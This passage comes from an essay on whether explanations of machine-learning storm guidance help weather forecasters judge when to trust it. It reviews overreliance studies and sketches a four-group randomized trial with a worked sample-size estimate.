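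Explanations can also help people decide when to use AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Experts who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Forecasters could receive this kind of global explanation in preseason training.

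### What a forecaster could check

Nobody can confirm a forecast until the weather happens, whereas anyone can check immediately whether the maze route crosses a wall. When forecasters have to decide, an explanation can help them check the information behind the forecast, and sometimes the model's past performance, but not whether the forecast is correct.

| Explanation | What a forecaster could check | What would remain uncertain |
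|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values for one storm | Whether those inputs match observations | Whether the model weighs them correctly |
| Heatmap over a radar image | Whether the highlighted echo is real | Why the echo changes the probability |
| Sensitivity map of a global model | Whether new upstream observations differ from the starting conditions | Whether the model responds with the right strength |
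| Similar past cases with the model's errors | Whether it has failed in such situations | Whether this storm will develop in the same way |
| Global ranking of predictors | Nothing specific to this storm | The whole forecast |

The SHAP values that exposed a road temperature of 29°C on a freezing night directed attention to one number, which a forecaster could compare with a nearby station in seconds. An explanation of the unexpected supercell behind a line of storms could similarly save the forecaster a search through dozens of fields.

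A heatmap over a hook echo is less useful because the forecaster has probably already seen the hook. Many storms with hooks do not produce tornadoes, so the map could look equally convincing for a hit and a false alarm. The testbed graphic had a similar weakness because it compared storms only with past severe ones. These displays are easy to read but do little to help forecasters judge whether the guidance is right.

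To make checking easy, an explanation must also be faithful to the model. In the mazes, the highlighted route always led to the exit the AI had chosen. An unfaithful attribution map could lead a forecaster to check the wrong field, and finding nothing wrong there might increase confidence in a bad forecast.

### How forecasting differs from these trials

In two of the trials, by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, explanations encouraged participants to accept wrong advice even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. But they made only 20 to 50 decisions. Forecasters also often learn within hours whether a forecast was right, and they may use the same model for years, which might teach them when to trust an explanation.

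Weather feedback is also harder to interpret. If guidance gives a 30% chance of hail and none falls, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Rare events slow learning further. If an office has 20 tornadic storms a year and the guidance misses a fifth of them, the forecasters there will together see only four misses a year, too few for any one of them to learn what an explanation usually looks like before a miss.

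Experience does not fully protect experts from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have built more trust than a forecaster would have in a new product.

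Forecasters can compare several models, which participants in most of these trials could not do. Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time and make their errors independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each has an even chance of being right. Forecasters can make this comparison in seconds without a heatmap. Real models often share training data or starting conditions, so their errors overlap and their agreement is weaker evidence than in this example. Even so, an explanation has to add something to this comparison, not just to a single model's output.

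Most learned storm guidance gives probabilities, so forecasters can adjust their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting the model's. If a forecaster would have given a 20% chance of hail, sees guidance of 60% and issues 50%, the forecast has moved 75% of the way to the guidance. The squared error drops from 0.64 to 0.25 if hail falls, but rises from 0.04 to 0.25 if it does not. Forecasters rely on the guidance well when they move further towards it in situations where doing so reduces the error on average.

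### A trial that would isolate the effect

To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to four groups with the same guidance:

- guidance alone
- guidance with a real explanation
- guidance with a random explanation that looks equally convincing
- guidance with calibrated confidence

For an explanation that lists influential predictors, the random version could be the list from another storm with a similar probability. For a heatmap, it could come from a copy of the network with random weights, since some methods outline the storm even then. If real and random explanations changed forecasters' decisions in the same way, the forecasters would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

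The confidence group would test whether a simpler display works as well. In *Why not both?* (2023), what people saw affected how closely their reliance followed the model's confidence. When they saw only explanations, the rates at which they relied on confident and unconfident predictions differed by less than two percentage points. A hail probability already expresses some confidence, so the display would have to add other information, such as how often the model's 70% forecasts had come true for similar storms.

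Archived storms would suit this trial better than live ones because researchers could include enough cases of wrong guidance, and no public warning would depend on a random explanation. Researchers could replay each storm in real time with the usual radar, observations and other models. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made 27% of their suggestions wrong, to provide enough errors without making participants distrust the AI entirely. A weather trial could use a similar share and then weight the results to match the model's normal error rate. The errors should come from both faulty inputs and correct inputs that the model weighs badly, because an explanation may expose only one of these problems.

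The main score would be the accuracy of the issued forecasts, measured by squared error, events detected and false alarms, and reported separately for cases where the guidance was right and where it was wrong. Researchers would need to define "right" before the trial, for instance as closer to the outcome than the forecast of a panel that had not seen the guidance. They should also record how long each decision takes, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a later warning.

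To measure how far the guidance changes a forecaster's mind, researchers would need an initial forecast. But Buçinca and colleagues used a similar request to make people think harder, so asking for an initial forecast might reduce overreliance in every group. Researchers could ask for one in a random half of the cases and check whether asking changes the results.

The required size of the trial depends on how often the guidance is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong guidance from 50% to 35%, each group would need about 170 decisions on wrong guidance. If each forecaster handled 40 storms, ten of them with wrong guidance, that would take 17 forecasters per group, or 68 in total. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same forecaster or about the same storm are not independent. Flora and colleagues report that Weather Service forecasters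 from 25 offices joined the testbed in 2022, all online. A trial of this size would therefore probably need more than one season, but the forecasters could take part from their own offices.
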